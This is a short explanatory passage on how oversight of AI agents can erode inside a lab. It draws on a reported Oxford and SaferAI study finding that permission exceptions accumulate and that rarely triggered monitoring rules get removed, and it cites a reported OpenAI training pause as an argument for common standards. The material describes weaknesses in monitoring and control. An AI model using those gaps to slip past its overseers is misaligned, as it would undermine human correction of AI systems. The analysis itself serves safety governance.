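Developers therefore have a reason to loosen restrictions once a system is in use. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes how researchers at Oxford and the organisation SaferAI applied three safety methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to a generic AI company based on public documents. They warn that permission exceptions pile up and staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, even though each decision seems sensible. The documents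 identify a role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit is complete, but none that can withdraw the approval.

After fifty exceptions, the system may be working in a domain that its safety case never covered. A developer could prevent this by making each exception expire unless someone updates the safety case to include it. That takes time, and rivals may not do the same. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work. According to Anews, it cited the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be cautious without falling behind.
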